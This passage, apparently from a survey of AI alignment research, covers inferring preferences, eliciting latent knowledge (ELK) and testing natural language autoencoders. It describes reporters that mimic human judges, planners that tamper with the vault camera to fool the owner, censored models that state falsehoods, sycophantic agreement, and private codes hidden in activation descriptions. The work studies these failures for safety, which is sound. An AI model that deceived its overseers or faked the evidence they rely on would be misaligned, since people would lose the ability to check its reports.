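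These are worst-case bounds, which allow the system any beliefs that fit the data. Observing the system in several environments tightens them, and so does knowing something about which variables cause which. But behaviour cannot help answer some questions, such as whether the system believes that a patient would have fared differently had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the range of possible answers always has width 1, however much behaviour the observer has seen.

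### Separating preferences from mistakes

A person's choices depend on what she wants and on how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which includes all her biases and turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who knows her policy π completely looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

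For any policy and any reward function at all, some planner connects them. Suppose the owner locks the vault every night.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Plans sensibly, with ordinary human biases | A safe diamond is good | She protects what she values |
| Plans for the opposite of the reward it is given | A safe diamond is bad | She wants the diamond stolen and always gets it wrong |
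| Produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes whichever action pays most at once | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |

All four pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her in more environments can't distinguish between them, although it could distinguish objective A from objective B.

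When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Running a planner on its reward function reproduces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The bottom two pairs in the table consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum length. A realistic account of the owner must also specify which of her actions are mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue makes it longer. The pair in which she wants the diamond stolen is almost exactly as simple as the realistic one, since it differs by two minus signs.

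They admit that program length depends on the programming language, and that one could design a language in which the realistic pair was shortest. They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about people's rewards or planning, which can't come from observing behaviour. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is irrational.

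One reply is that the same argument would apply to physics, where a preference for simplicity seems to work well. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they could also choose a degenerate combination, such as no laws and a complete list of events. If the shortest program that predicts the owner happened to combine a planner with a reward function, the realistic pair would add almost no complexity, and the degenerate pairs would lose their advantage.

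Defenders of the result answer that the universe may well run on simple laws, but it would be astonishing if a human brain contained a reward function and tried to maximise it. The shortest program would then contain no planner or reward, and any pair extracted from it could be strange. This revives the doubt about whether people have a utility function. The reply about physics also does little to rule out the reversed pair, which stays nearly as simple as the realistic one whatever the shortest program is.

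Another possible solution is to treat apparent mistakes as a sensible use of limited time and computing power, which would narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann respond that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

The result shows that some assumption is necessary, but a fairly weak one may resolve much of the ambiguity. If we assume that people usually prefer what they pick in easy choices they understand, we can reject the idea that the owner wants to be robbed. Subtler questions, such as whether she fears losses or really cares more about them than about equal gains, need assumptions that people may not agree on.

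### When evaluators misjudge what they see

People who train AI systems often rate behaviour instead of demonstrating it, and their ratings depend on what they believe happened. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so training rewarded it for hovering there. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes assigning each rating to the behaviour the evaluator believed she saw. If she gave 10 points because she thought the hand had grasped the ball, those 10 points count as the value of grasping it.

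They describe behaviour by features such as "the ball is grasped", each present to some degree. A person's true valuation of a piece of behaviour is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by the degree to which it is present. Her rating is the same sum, but with the degrees she believes are present. If the observer knows those beliefs, each rating gives an equation in the unknown values.

Suppose every video convinces the evaluator that the ball is both grasped and undamaged, and she always gives 10. The observer can tell that the two features are worth 10 together, but not how much each contributes. If she also gives 7 to a video in which she believes the ball is grasped but damaged, the observer can work out that grasping is worth 7 and avoiding damage is worth 3. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when ratings leave no ambiguity about the value of any behaviour possible in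 the environment. A belief model is complete if the beliefs that the observations produce can be added and scaled to give every combination of features that can occur.

In practice, nobody has a list of an evaluator's features, let alone her beliefs about them, so they introduce belief model covering. One belief model covers another if it can represent every valuation the other can, together with the ratings that valuation would produce. A covering model that is also complete can replace the true one without loss. They show that covering holds if there is a linear translation from the model's features to the evaluator's that also fits her beliefs about what she observes. This translation is a version of φ that has to exist but doesn't have to be written down.

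For example, suppose a model has separate features for grasping the ball from the left and from the right. It covers an evaluator who thinks only in terms of grasping, because her single feature is the sum of those two. But if all the videos show grasps from the left, the model isn't complete, because her ratings don't determine the value of a grasp from the right. Assuming that both grasps have the same value makes it complete. A model with more features is more likely to cover the true one, but it needs more varied ratings or more assumptions to be complete.

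Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain most of the features people use. The proposal is preliminary, and they report no experiments on it. It also relies on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because it attributes bad ratings to false beliefs and assumes the evaluator's values are sound. If she approves of a hovering hand because she is tired or likes the look of it, the method will overestimate how much she values grasping.

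### The reward implied by a language model's probabilities

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this without fitting a separate reward function first. The training goal is to raise the expected reward while staying close to a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. A constant λ sets the penalty for moving away from it, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a prompt x and an answer y, the model that best meets this goal gives y the probability

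π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to that prompt. Suppose λ is 1 and training raises one answer's probability from 2% to 6% while lowering another's from 3% to 1.5%. The rewards then differ by log 3 − log 0.5 = log 6, or about 1.79. Under the usual model of noisy comparisons, people would prefer the first answer 6 times out of 7.

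This formula recovers a reward from a model exactly, except for an unknown constant for each prompt. It can rank two answers to the same medical question, but it can't show whether the better one is preferable to an answer to a legal question. It also can't show whether every answer the model might give to a prompt is bad.

The reward is also relative to the reference model. If both models are as likely to recommend a dangerous dose as a safe one, and these probabilities are the same in each model, the formula gives the two answers equal rewards. Someone reading r alone would miss the tendency to recommend the dangerous dose, because it is already in the reference model.

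The formula defines a reward from any two models that give every answer a nonzero probability, even if nobody trained either of them on preferences. Such a reward therefore always exists, just as there is always a utility function that scores a system 1 for doing whatever it does. The reward is evidence about what people want only if it predicts their choices between new answers.

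## Translators that pass every check and are still wrong

Several translations can produce the same correct answers, just as several objectives can explain the same choices. Christiano and colleagues suggest recovering information from the SmartVault's predictor by training a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply reliable answers only for easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and anyone can tell what happened, but the reporter must also answer correctly about plans that nobody can follow. Getting it to do so is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

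Two different reporters would do equally well on the easy cases. A direct translator looks up the diamond in the predictor's variables and converts the result into the owner's terms, which amounts to computing φ. A human simulator works out what the owner would conclude from the predicted video and the actions. The owner's conclusions about easy cases are correct, so the two reporters give identical answers. If she mislabels a few cases, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces her mistakes. When a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

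### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues study such failures with a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a case that defeats it. A case counts only if the system understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and has the information to give a better one.

The builder might have the vault's operator label the results. An operator who exploits one of a hundred flaws in the camera's software knows she did, while an observer may not think of that flaw. A reporter that imitates the observer would therefore lose points. But a reporter that checks for all hundred flaws would not lose points, even if it reasons entirely in human concepts. It would still miss an attack based on physics that people don't know.

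AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but training a network to make predictions may be much easier than training one to explain them. Christiano and colleagues compare a successor to AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a system that could explain why they fold that way. If explanations lag behind predictions, a reporter can pass every test using only the physics that the assistants can explain. People could instead adopt whatever model predicts best, but that model may contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, so they could not label the cases.

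### The intended map and the indirect map

Paul Christiano also gave the problem a formal version. The system and the human each have a world model that predicts what a camera would show. Let O(s) be the video that the system expects in state s. The intended map is φ, which sends a state with a safe diamond to "safe" and a state with a hacked camera to "faked". The indirect map, φ*, goes through the video:

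φ*(h|s) = P(h | the video is O(s)),

where P is the human's probability for state h after seeing that video. If a hacked camera shows exactly what an honest one would, φ* can't distinguish the two states. It sends both mostly to "safe", because people think hacking is rare.

Suppose the owner gives a safe diamond a utility of 1 and a stolen one 0. She thinks that tampering has a probability of 0.001 and always conceals a theft. Without tampering, she expects the diamond to be safe 90% of the time and the camera to show the truth. When the video shows the diamond, she therefore believes it is safe with probability

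(0.999 × 0.9) / (0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001) ≈ 0.999.

She can't follow the system's plans, so she draws the same conclusion whichever plan produced the video.

| | Chance that the video shows the diamond | Score using φ | Score using φ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plan | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.999 ≈ 0.90 |
| Tampering plan | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |

A planner that relies on the indirect map chooses to tamper, and making the owner more suspicious doesn't change that. If she thought tampering had a probability of 0.5, then after seeing the diamond on video she would assign a probability of only 0.47 to its being there. The tampering plan would score about 0.47 and the other plan about 0.43. Suspicion lowers both scores in the same proportion, so the tampering plan still scores higher.

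### Why the wrong map may be easier to learn

A system that already models people, perhaps to predict what they will write, could reuse that model to guess their answers. Christiano distinguishes this from the indirect map, which needs only a person's picture of the world, not a model of how she thinks or talks. The map's one flaw is that it assumes the video is accurate. Because it reasons from her picture without error, developers can't expose it by looking for copied mistakes, and perfect labels don't penalise it.

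Christiano compares the direct and indirect translators by how much information each takes to specify. Both need the system's world model and a way of answering questions from human states. The direct translator also needs φ, and the indirect one also needs the human's world model. People tend to settle on simple models that predict what they see, so the human's model may take little extra to describe once the system's model of the same world is specified. There is no comparable reason for φ to be short. However, φ and the system's model together nearly determine the human's model, so including φ might shorten the rest of the description by as much as it adds. Christiano was not very confident in the argument but thought it plausible enough to treat the problem as real.

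If "diamond" is a natural latent, the right conditions guarantee that some function φ recovers it from the system's variables, but training may still produce φ* instead.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

Since the training answers don't distinguish the simulator from the direct translator, developers could penalise a feature of how the simulator works, such as its complexity. But a complexity penalty favours the simulator when the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain the owner's whole model of the world, which has a fixed size. The direct translator only has to specify where each concept appears in the predictor, but that specification can grow with the predictor. For example, a rule for counting the people in a room gets longer if the predictor models molecules instead of rigid bodies, and longer still if it models atoms.

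Penalising computation time is more promising. The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has computed, but the simulator has to start again from the video. This advantage disappears if the training cases require only easy inferences about the owner's world. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly chosen dataset would make simulation slow enough for the penalty to favour the direct translator.

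"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that read the predicted video, because the predictor works out where the diamond is before it computes the video. This fails if what the owner will believe becomes clear before what will happen. For example, a robber might rig the camera first and decide later whether to steal the diamond. A reporter that stops early to save time can answer "safe" as soon as the camera is rigged.

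A direct translator also works with only a few predictors, because it depends on what each of a predictor's variables means, whereas a simulator works with any predictor whose videos it can read. Developers could penalise translators for working with many predictors, but a simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising one predictor and giving nonsense answers for all others. A predictor is easy to memorise if it has a short description, as a physical model with many atoms and few laws does.

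Comparing answers across cases might also expose a simulator. Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, but the fake video flickers in one of them. The simulator reports tampering only in the case with the flicker. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reporter could usually learn to make its answers look consistent, but they think some consistency check might make faking consistency harder than answering honestly.

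Christiano's continuity proposal applies the same idea to the map itself. Under φ, a faked scene and its slightly flickering neighbours all translate to "faked". Under φ*, the translation jumps from "safe" to "faked" once the flicker becomes visible. To rule out such jumps, let t be a change described in words, such as "the camera turns slightly to the left", and let f and g carry out that change in the system's model and the human's. The requirement is

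φ(f(t, s)) = g(t, φ(s)),

so that changing the scene and then translating it gives the same result as translating it and then changing it. The difficulty is finding f. To know which change in the system's variables corresponds to turning the camera, one already needs a translation, and the indirect map can supply a wrong one. Treating a small numerical change in the system's state as a small change in the world avoids this circularity, but Christiano thinks that assumption is brittle.

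### More sensors or a readable map

Richer observations would make the indirect map harder to specify, since it has to describe how people gather evidence. If AI helpers kept inventing new sensors, φ might eventually become the simpler map. But people would need the helpers to explain the readings, which is another translation problem. The helpers might also run out of new ideas and just build smaller cameras. Christiano suspects that a reporter could summarise the contest between sensors and attackers without modelling every device. Richer observations would then give φ only a modest, fixed advantage, unless sensors became impossible to fool. He also finds it odd to need new sensors to extract information the system already has.

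A human-readable map would let people inspect the translation instead of judging it by its answers. Parts of the map might be readable, since the output of φ is already in human terms. Tools that describe activations in words have a similar purpose. Christiano had no algorithm for producing such a map. A readable entry for "diamond" would help only if people could also understand the variables it refers to, and in a large predictor those variables may have no short explanation.

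The reporter could also explain the mismatch instead of choosing between answers that don't fit. If Alice has unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill, neither "sick" nor "not sick" conveys the information the system has. A reply that mentioned the bacteria would be better, but training a reporter to give such a reply requires a target other than φ.

### Concepts that people lack

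Even the correct φ discards information. Suppose a plan involves tiny machines that people have no concept of and that could overpower humanity. After translation, people might appear to be in full control.

Christiano initially thought this would be a severe problem but came to think it was probably manageable, mainly because events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand. If the machines subtly biased brain activity so that people ended up making more paperclips, people could recognize the bias towards paperclips even though each change might look random to them. A system that causes this bias, or could prevent it, must have worked out something about the long-term effects, and that reasoning can be translated even if the machines themselves can't be described in human terms. If computers built from the machines do the planning, the system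 must either simulate their calculations or have reasons to expect a certain result, and either could be translated.

He also doesn't expect people to evaluate the distant future straight away. They can ask the system to keep them safe, preserve their options and let them deliberate. In time they would learn about the machines and could judge for themselves.

This argument is persuasive about hidden threats to things people already value, but weaker when people would come to value a distinction they can't yet draw. In 1763, nobody knew that "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a plan had turned a lump of jadeite in a vault into nephrite. A reporter asked whether the jade was still there could correctly answer "yes". People could recognise the harm if the change hurt anyone, but no familiar consequence would warn them if it deprived their descendants of jadeite they would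 have treasured for its own sake. The reporter could check whether its answer would change under different, more precise definitions of "jade", and warn people if it would. They would then know that the answer left something out, but not whether to accept the plan.

### Making the approved answers true

A further objection comes from logic. The reporter can be treated as a dictionary that assigns each word to something in the predictor's network. Even if the reporter never says anything false according to its dictionary, training rewards any dictionary that makes the approved answers true, so "diamond" could refer to eggs as long as those answers were still true.

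Accidental matches are easy to find in a large network. Suppose people have labelled 20 cases "yes" or "no", and the network has a million on-off variables that are unrelated to the question and behave like coin flips. Each variable has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all the labels, so we should expect about one match. If the reporter may also use rules such as "these two variables agree", we should expect about half a million pairs to match. With 60 labels, we would expect almost no matches of either kind.

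More labels don't rule out interpretations that depend on the labeller. If the predictor models people, "diamond in the room" could refer to its representation of what a person believes. A reporter could also predict the approved answer and then construct an interpretation under which it is true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. Requiring answers to be true under some interpretation is therefore too weak unless something else determines the interpretation, though the theorem doesn't show that training would produce such a reporter.

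One suggested remedy is to train the reporter on explanations by experts who study the network's parts, and to follow each concept from when it first forms in training. A concept's history may help determine what it refers to, as it does for names. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846, which nobody could learn from the planet's present position in a model of the solar system. The reporter would still copy any systematic mistakes the experts made.

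### Extending a concept without limit

Another argument casts doubt on whether any automatic method could safely extend human concepts beyond easy cases. Suppose a method guaranteed that its reporters would never answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", and would always answer "yes" correctly in at least one case outside the set that people can label. Developers could add the new cases to the training data and run the method again. If they could always find a suitable predictor, the process would stop only once it had covered every case.

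That would be surprising, because extending a concept often depends on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but no food on Earth can sustain the dog, so it starves. Calling this dog "healthy" would be a serious mistake, whereas nobody would mind calling a mirror-image diamond "in the vault". A finite set of answers about ordinary dogs and diamonds doesn't seem to contain this difference. Proponents of this argument conclude that such a method is probably impossible, though they acknowledge that they have no formal proof.

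This argument relies heavily on the guarantees. If each round instead carries an independent 1% risk of a false "yes", the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one is 37%, so developers have a reason to stop. A system could also improve for ever without learning to handle every case. For example, a classifier that decides whether essays are about astrology could keep learning to ignore one more blank space at the end. Finally, a reporter could answer "ambiguous" about the mirror-image dog, and a planner could choose a plan whose result was clear. But the proponents point out that recognising which unfamiliar cases are ambiguous may itself require knowing what people care about.

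### Translating without a bilingual speaker

Christiano compares these difficulties to translating Klingon. A language model trains on plenty of English and Klingon, but no text appears in both languages and nobody speaks both. The model becomes fluent in each, so it probably has most of what it needs to translate between them, but it is hard to work out what to reward.

Human raters can't tell which of two English translations is better. Two AI systems could debate whether "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success", but the evidence is spread thinly over many passages, and every passage contains other words with disputed meanings. If someone asks the model to complete a sentence about what researchers concluded the word meant, it will predict their conclusion, which makes it a human simulator that can be wrong wherever the researchers would be.

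Christiano tentatively suggests training a helper that explains Klingon terms, and rewarding it when people with its help get better at predicting the next Klingon word. Among helpers that do equally well, developers would need to favour those whose explanations are likely to be right, and he had no reliable way to do this. Jha and colleagues also used unpaired data when they successfully translated between text embeddings, but they could check their translations against correct answers, which nobody could do for the Klingon.

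### Experiments on untruthful models

According to these arguments, training could produce either a reporter that tells the truth or one that only appears to. Experiments can show which result simple methods give in practice. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, Bob's version accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 25 + 31 = 56 and accepts 66. They trained 96 such models, using eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

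They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict Alice's answers. In Alice's prompts, "the correct answer" and "what the model will output" are the same, so a probe trained on them could learn to track either one. The two differ in Bob's prompts, where the best method still recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

A harder test trained probes only on easy questions from Alice and tested them on hard questions from Bob. The score was the chance that a probe rated a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best method scored 0.79. Probes trained on Bob's errors scored 0.53 and probes trained on the truth scored 0.87, so the best method closed about 75% of the gap between them. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth, so the result depended on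 choosing the right layer.

A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. It did worse on topics where the models had barely learned Bob's errors, which suggests that it picked up the change in behaviour, though it may also have been reacting to the name "Bob".

The experiment is evidence against the idea that a reporter will naturally imitate outputs. But it is a mild test of ELK, because the researchers added the errors to models that already knew many of the answers, mostly by changing a small number of parameters. When they retrained all the parameters, the best method's recovery on the harder test fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. People also knew the answers to the questions, so the experiment did not test concepts that people lack.

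Some models give false answers even though researchers didn't build them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. The Qwen3 models often made false claims about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but occasionally answered correctly, which suggests that they had the information. Casademunt and colleagues tested the models on 90 questions with more than 1,500 associated facts.

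When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, the censored models did nearly as well as an uncensored one. Probes trained on unrelated statements were similarly accurate and took less compute to run. Further training on honest answers about other subjects also made the models more truthful, but no technique removed every falsehood. Censorship led these models to give false answers but did little to make them misjudge those answers when asked about them separately. In a reporter trained on human judgements, answering and judging answers are not separate in this way, because the same human judgements shape every answer it gives.

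*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) changes the training instead. It tells the model how reliable each piece of feedback is, then asks it to behave as if its evaluator were ideal. This resembles inoculation prompting, a 2025 technique that explicitly justifies bad behaviour in the training prompts so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere.

In one of their experiments, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned s points, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and measured how much the evaluator liked agreement. Without knowing s, a model would gain little by rejecting wrong answers, since accepting them earned about as many points on average. With labels showing s, the model could learn when accepting a wrong answer earned more. The researchers then gave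 it a label of 0, stricter than any in training.

With the labels, models accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, down from 47.9%. Models learned to use the labels in six of the nine training runs and kept agreeing with users in the other three. In a second experiment, on political writing, labels raised the share of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the 82.0% the model scored before any training on the biased articles.

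A model that has learned how answers vary with the evaluator's reliability might become a direct translator by extrapolating to an evaluator who is never fooled. This is plausible, but the arithmetic task hardly tests it, because training already rewarded the truth whenever s was below 1, and anyone can check a one-digit sum. With the SmartVault, even the best available evaluator may believe a faked video, so every evaluator labeled in training could be someone the same trick would fool. The model could then end up with the indirect map again, by interpreting "ideal evaluator" as a person who reasons perfectly from the video.

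In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, one that works however training shapes the system. The experiments with Alice and Bob, censored models and labelled feedback don't settle that question, because in all of them the researchers measured success on facts they could check.

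## How translations of internal states are tested

People can check a reporter's answers about sums or the Tiananmen protests because they already know the facts. Nobody knows the correct translation of most of what a network represents, so researchers test translations indirectly. In a round-trip test, they translate an internal state into words and back, then compare the result with the original. They can also use the translation to predict the model's behaviour, or edit the internal state and see whether behaviour changes as the translation implies. Or they can train a model to pursue an objective they have chosen, then ask auditors who haven't been told the objective to identify it.

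| Test | What a pass shows | How a poor translation can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | The words contain enough information to recover the state | The words are a private code, or they identify the state but misdescribe it |
| Prediction of behaviour | The translation carries information about what the system does | The same prediction follows from the input alone |
| Intervention | The edited part of the state affects behaviour | The rest of the translation is wrong, or the map itself does the work |
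| Planted objective | The method can find at least one objective of that kind | The planted objective is easier to find than one that training produced by accident |

### Preserving meaning and producing the right behaviour

A translation can lead people to act correctly while giving them a false belief. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied networks that had learned to cooperate in games by exchanging vectors of numbers, a language the researchers called neuralese. No text exists in both neuralese and English, and nobody speaks both.

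In a version of one of their examples, a speaker sees a large triangle, a large hexagon or a small octagon, and a listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small". The speaker's language has a name for each shape. The listener's language has only "few", for shapes with few sides, and "many", for the others. The translation of "hexagon" that best preserves its meaning is "many", but this leaves the listener unsure whether the shape is the hexagon or the octagon, and so which lever to pull. Translating it as "few" makes the listener pull the correct lever, but only because the listener wrongly believes the shape is the triangle. The listener would then give the wrong answer if the next task were to count the sides.

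Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve meaning. They represent a message's meaning by the probabilities a listener would assign to the speaker's possible situations after receiving it. The best translation is the message whose probabilities have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original's, averaged over the contexts in which speakers use it. If this divergence is at most D and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a listener who acts sensibly on the translation loses at most √(2D) in expected reward compared with one who understands the original. When D is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. But "many" has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from "hexagon", which puts the bound above 1, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

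One study tested beliefs and behaviour separately in a driving game, in which two cars that can't see each other have to reach their destinations without colliding. In the belief test, a network received a translated human message and guessed which of two situations the human had been in. It was right 61% of the time with the study's own method and 45%, no better than guessing, with a method that chose the message most likely to be sent in the same situations. Yet the cars completed 67% of games with either method, and 64% with random translations. Average rewards for the two methods were also close, at 1.54 and 1.49, so a test of behaviour alone would hardly have shown which method's translations conveyed the speaker's situation.

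### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation into English, then tests the translation by reconstructing the activation from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained NLAs for three of the company's Claude models.

The model being read, called the target, stays fixed. While it processes a text, researchers record its activation h at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with h in place of one of the prompt's words. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. Another copy, the reconstructor, which ends at the layer h came from, reads only this description and produces a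 vector ĥ.

Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and earns more when the reconstructor gets closer to h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

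A plain copy of the target writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it was never trained on such input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and guesses which features a language model would use to predict the next words. The researchers train the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The warm start alone typically scores 0.3 to 0.4, and round-trip training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

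A description can score well without being readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. The training therefore also penalises the verbaliser for moving away from the word probabilities it had after the warm start, again measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the warm start and this penalty keep the descriptions in fluent English.

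Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor used was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the round trip leaves out

When Wentworth suggested rewarding two translators for a successful round trip, a commenter pointed out that they could succeed by writing down the original and reading it back. NLA descriptions sometimes quote the text that the target model was reading, though they are too short to copy a long passage. The reconstructor can also produce nearly the right vector from a description that is almost entirely false, and this problem is harder to notice.

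Researchers who replicated the method in 2026 trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, using 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in the original work on that model. For one NLA, they told Claude to make its warm-start guesses false. After the full training, this NLA scored 0.68, against 0.70 for one that had started from ordinary guesses. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each claim in the NLAs' descriptions of activations from 1,000 new texts. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text, so "about dogs" would be plausible for a passage about greyhounds. Of the claims made by the NLA with the false start, 99.3% were implausible. For the ordinary NLA, 21% of claims were plausible after the warm start and 7.6% at the end of training.

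One possible explanation is that a few true details are enough to reconstruct the activation. Claude's false guesses still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word scored 0.67. The falsehoods may also have varied with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor learned to decode. When every guess ended with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, training removed that sentence within 100 steps. It took up space without distinguishing one activation from another, whereas a falsehood that varies with the activation can help identify it.

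These figures may not apply to larger models. In the original work on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. The NLA in that work had a reconstruction score of 0.61, lower than the replication's, so a higher score does not reliably mean that an NLA's descriptions are more accurate.

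*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from a published NLA for the same Qwen model by changing each to a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Only about 2% of the changes made a detectable difference. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But simple probes also recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general topic. Many of the details in the verbaliser's descriptions may therefore be absent from the activation.

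In a second experiment, Dingeto trained small models on stories built from templates, so that the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording carried the information needed for reconstruction. For instance, the pair might use "lamp" for every story that contained a rug. Dingeto exposed these codes by swapping in a reconstructor that had not been trained on the verbaliser's descriptions. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the claims in coded positions affected the result, but with the new one only 8% to 23% did, while true claims kept their effect. A round-trip test is therefore more convincing when the reconstructor has not been trained with the verbaliser.

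Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that simple probes can read chosen facts from its activations. After such training, a new probe on the small language model Pythia-160M gave a true claim about those facts a higher rating than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the training. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to contain lies and still reconstruct well, the figures were 95% with the training and 51% without it. Developers must choose the facts in advance, so the method helps to check for a known danger but not to discover an unexpected one.

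Even a description that is true of the text may be wrong about the model. Šekrst and Geld consider a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". The verbaliser lists these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the vector. If someone replaced the claim about softening bad news with one about estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector. A description that identifies the state passes the round trip, even if its account of what the state does is wrong.

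Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the trend was noisy. This does not answer Šekrst and Geld, because the claims were about the input text, not the model's reasoning. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, although the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true, and confirming any conclusion by another method.

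### Whether a description adds anything to the input

The information that lets a description predict a model's behaviour may come from the text the model was reading, which people can already see. On several tests of what a model had inferred or would do, NLA descriptions became more useful during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably have done well on all of these tests.

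In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues compared two older methods, Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), with a language model that saw only the text. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of a language model that has had no further training. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. A typical test question asks for the currency of a country mentioned in the text. Using Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% of such questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when it saw only the text and the question.

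To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as made-up countries and foods. The verbaliser was not trained on these biographies, so it could answer questions about them only by reading the target's activations. Both methods, LIT and Patchscopes, scored zero on every attribute. The researchers then reversed the setup, so that the verbaliser had learned about invented people and the target had not. A faithful translation would have contained none of these people's attributes, but LIT named the correct ones 12% to 45% of the time and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so chance may explain some of the correct answers, but much of the information probably came from the verbaliser's own training.

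Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, and their models had only about eight billion parameters. Their result still matters for NLAs because an NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, with everything the target has learned. A correct description could therefore come from the activation or from that shared knowledge.

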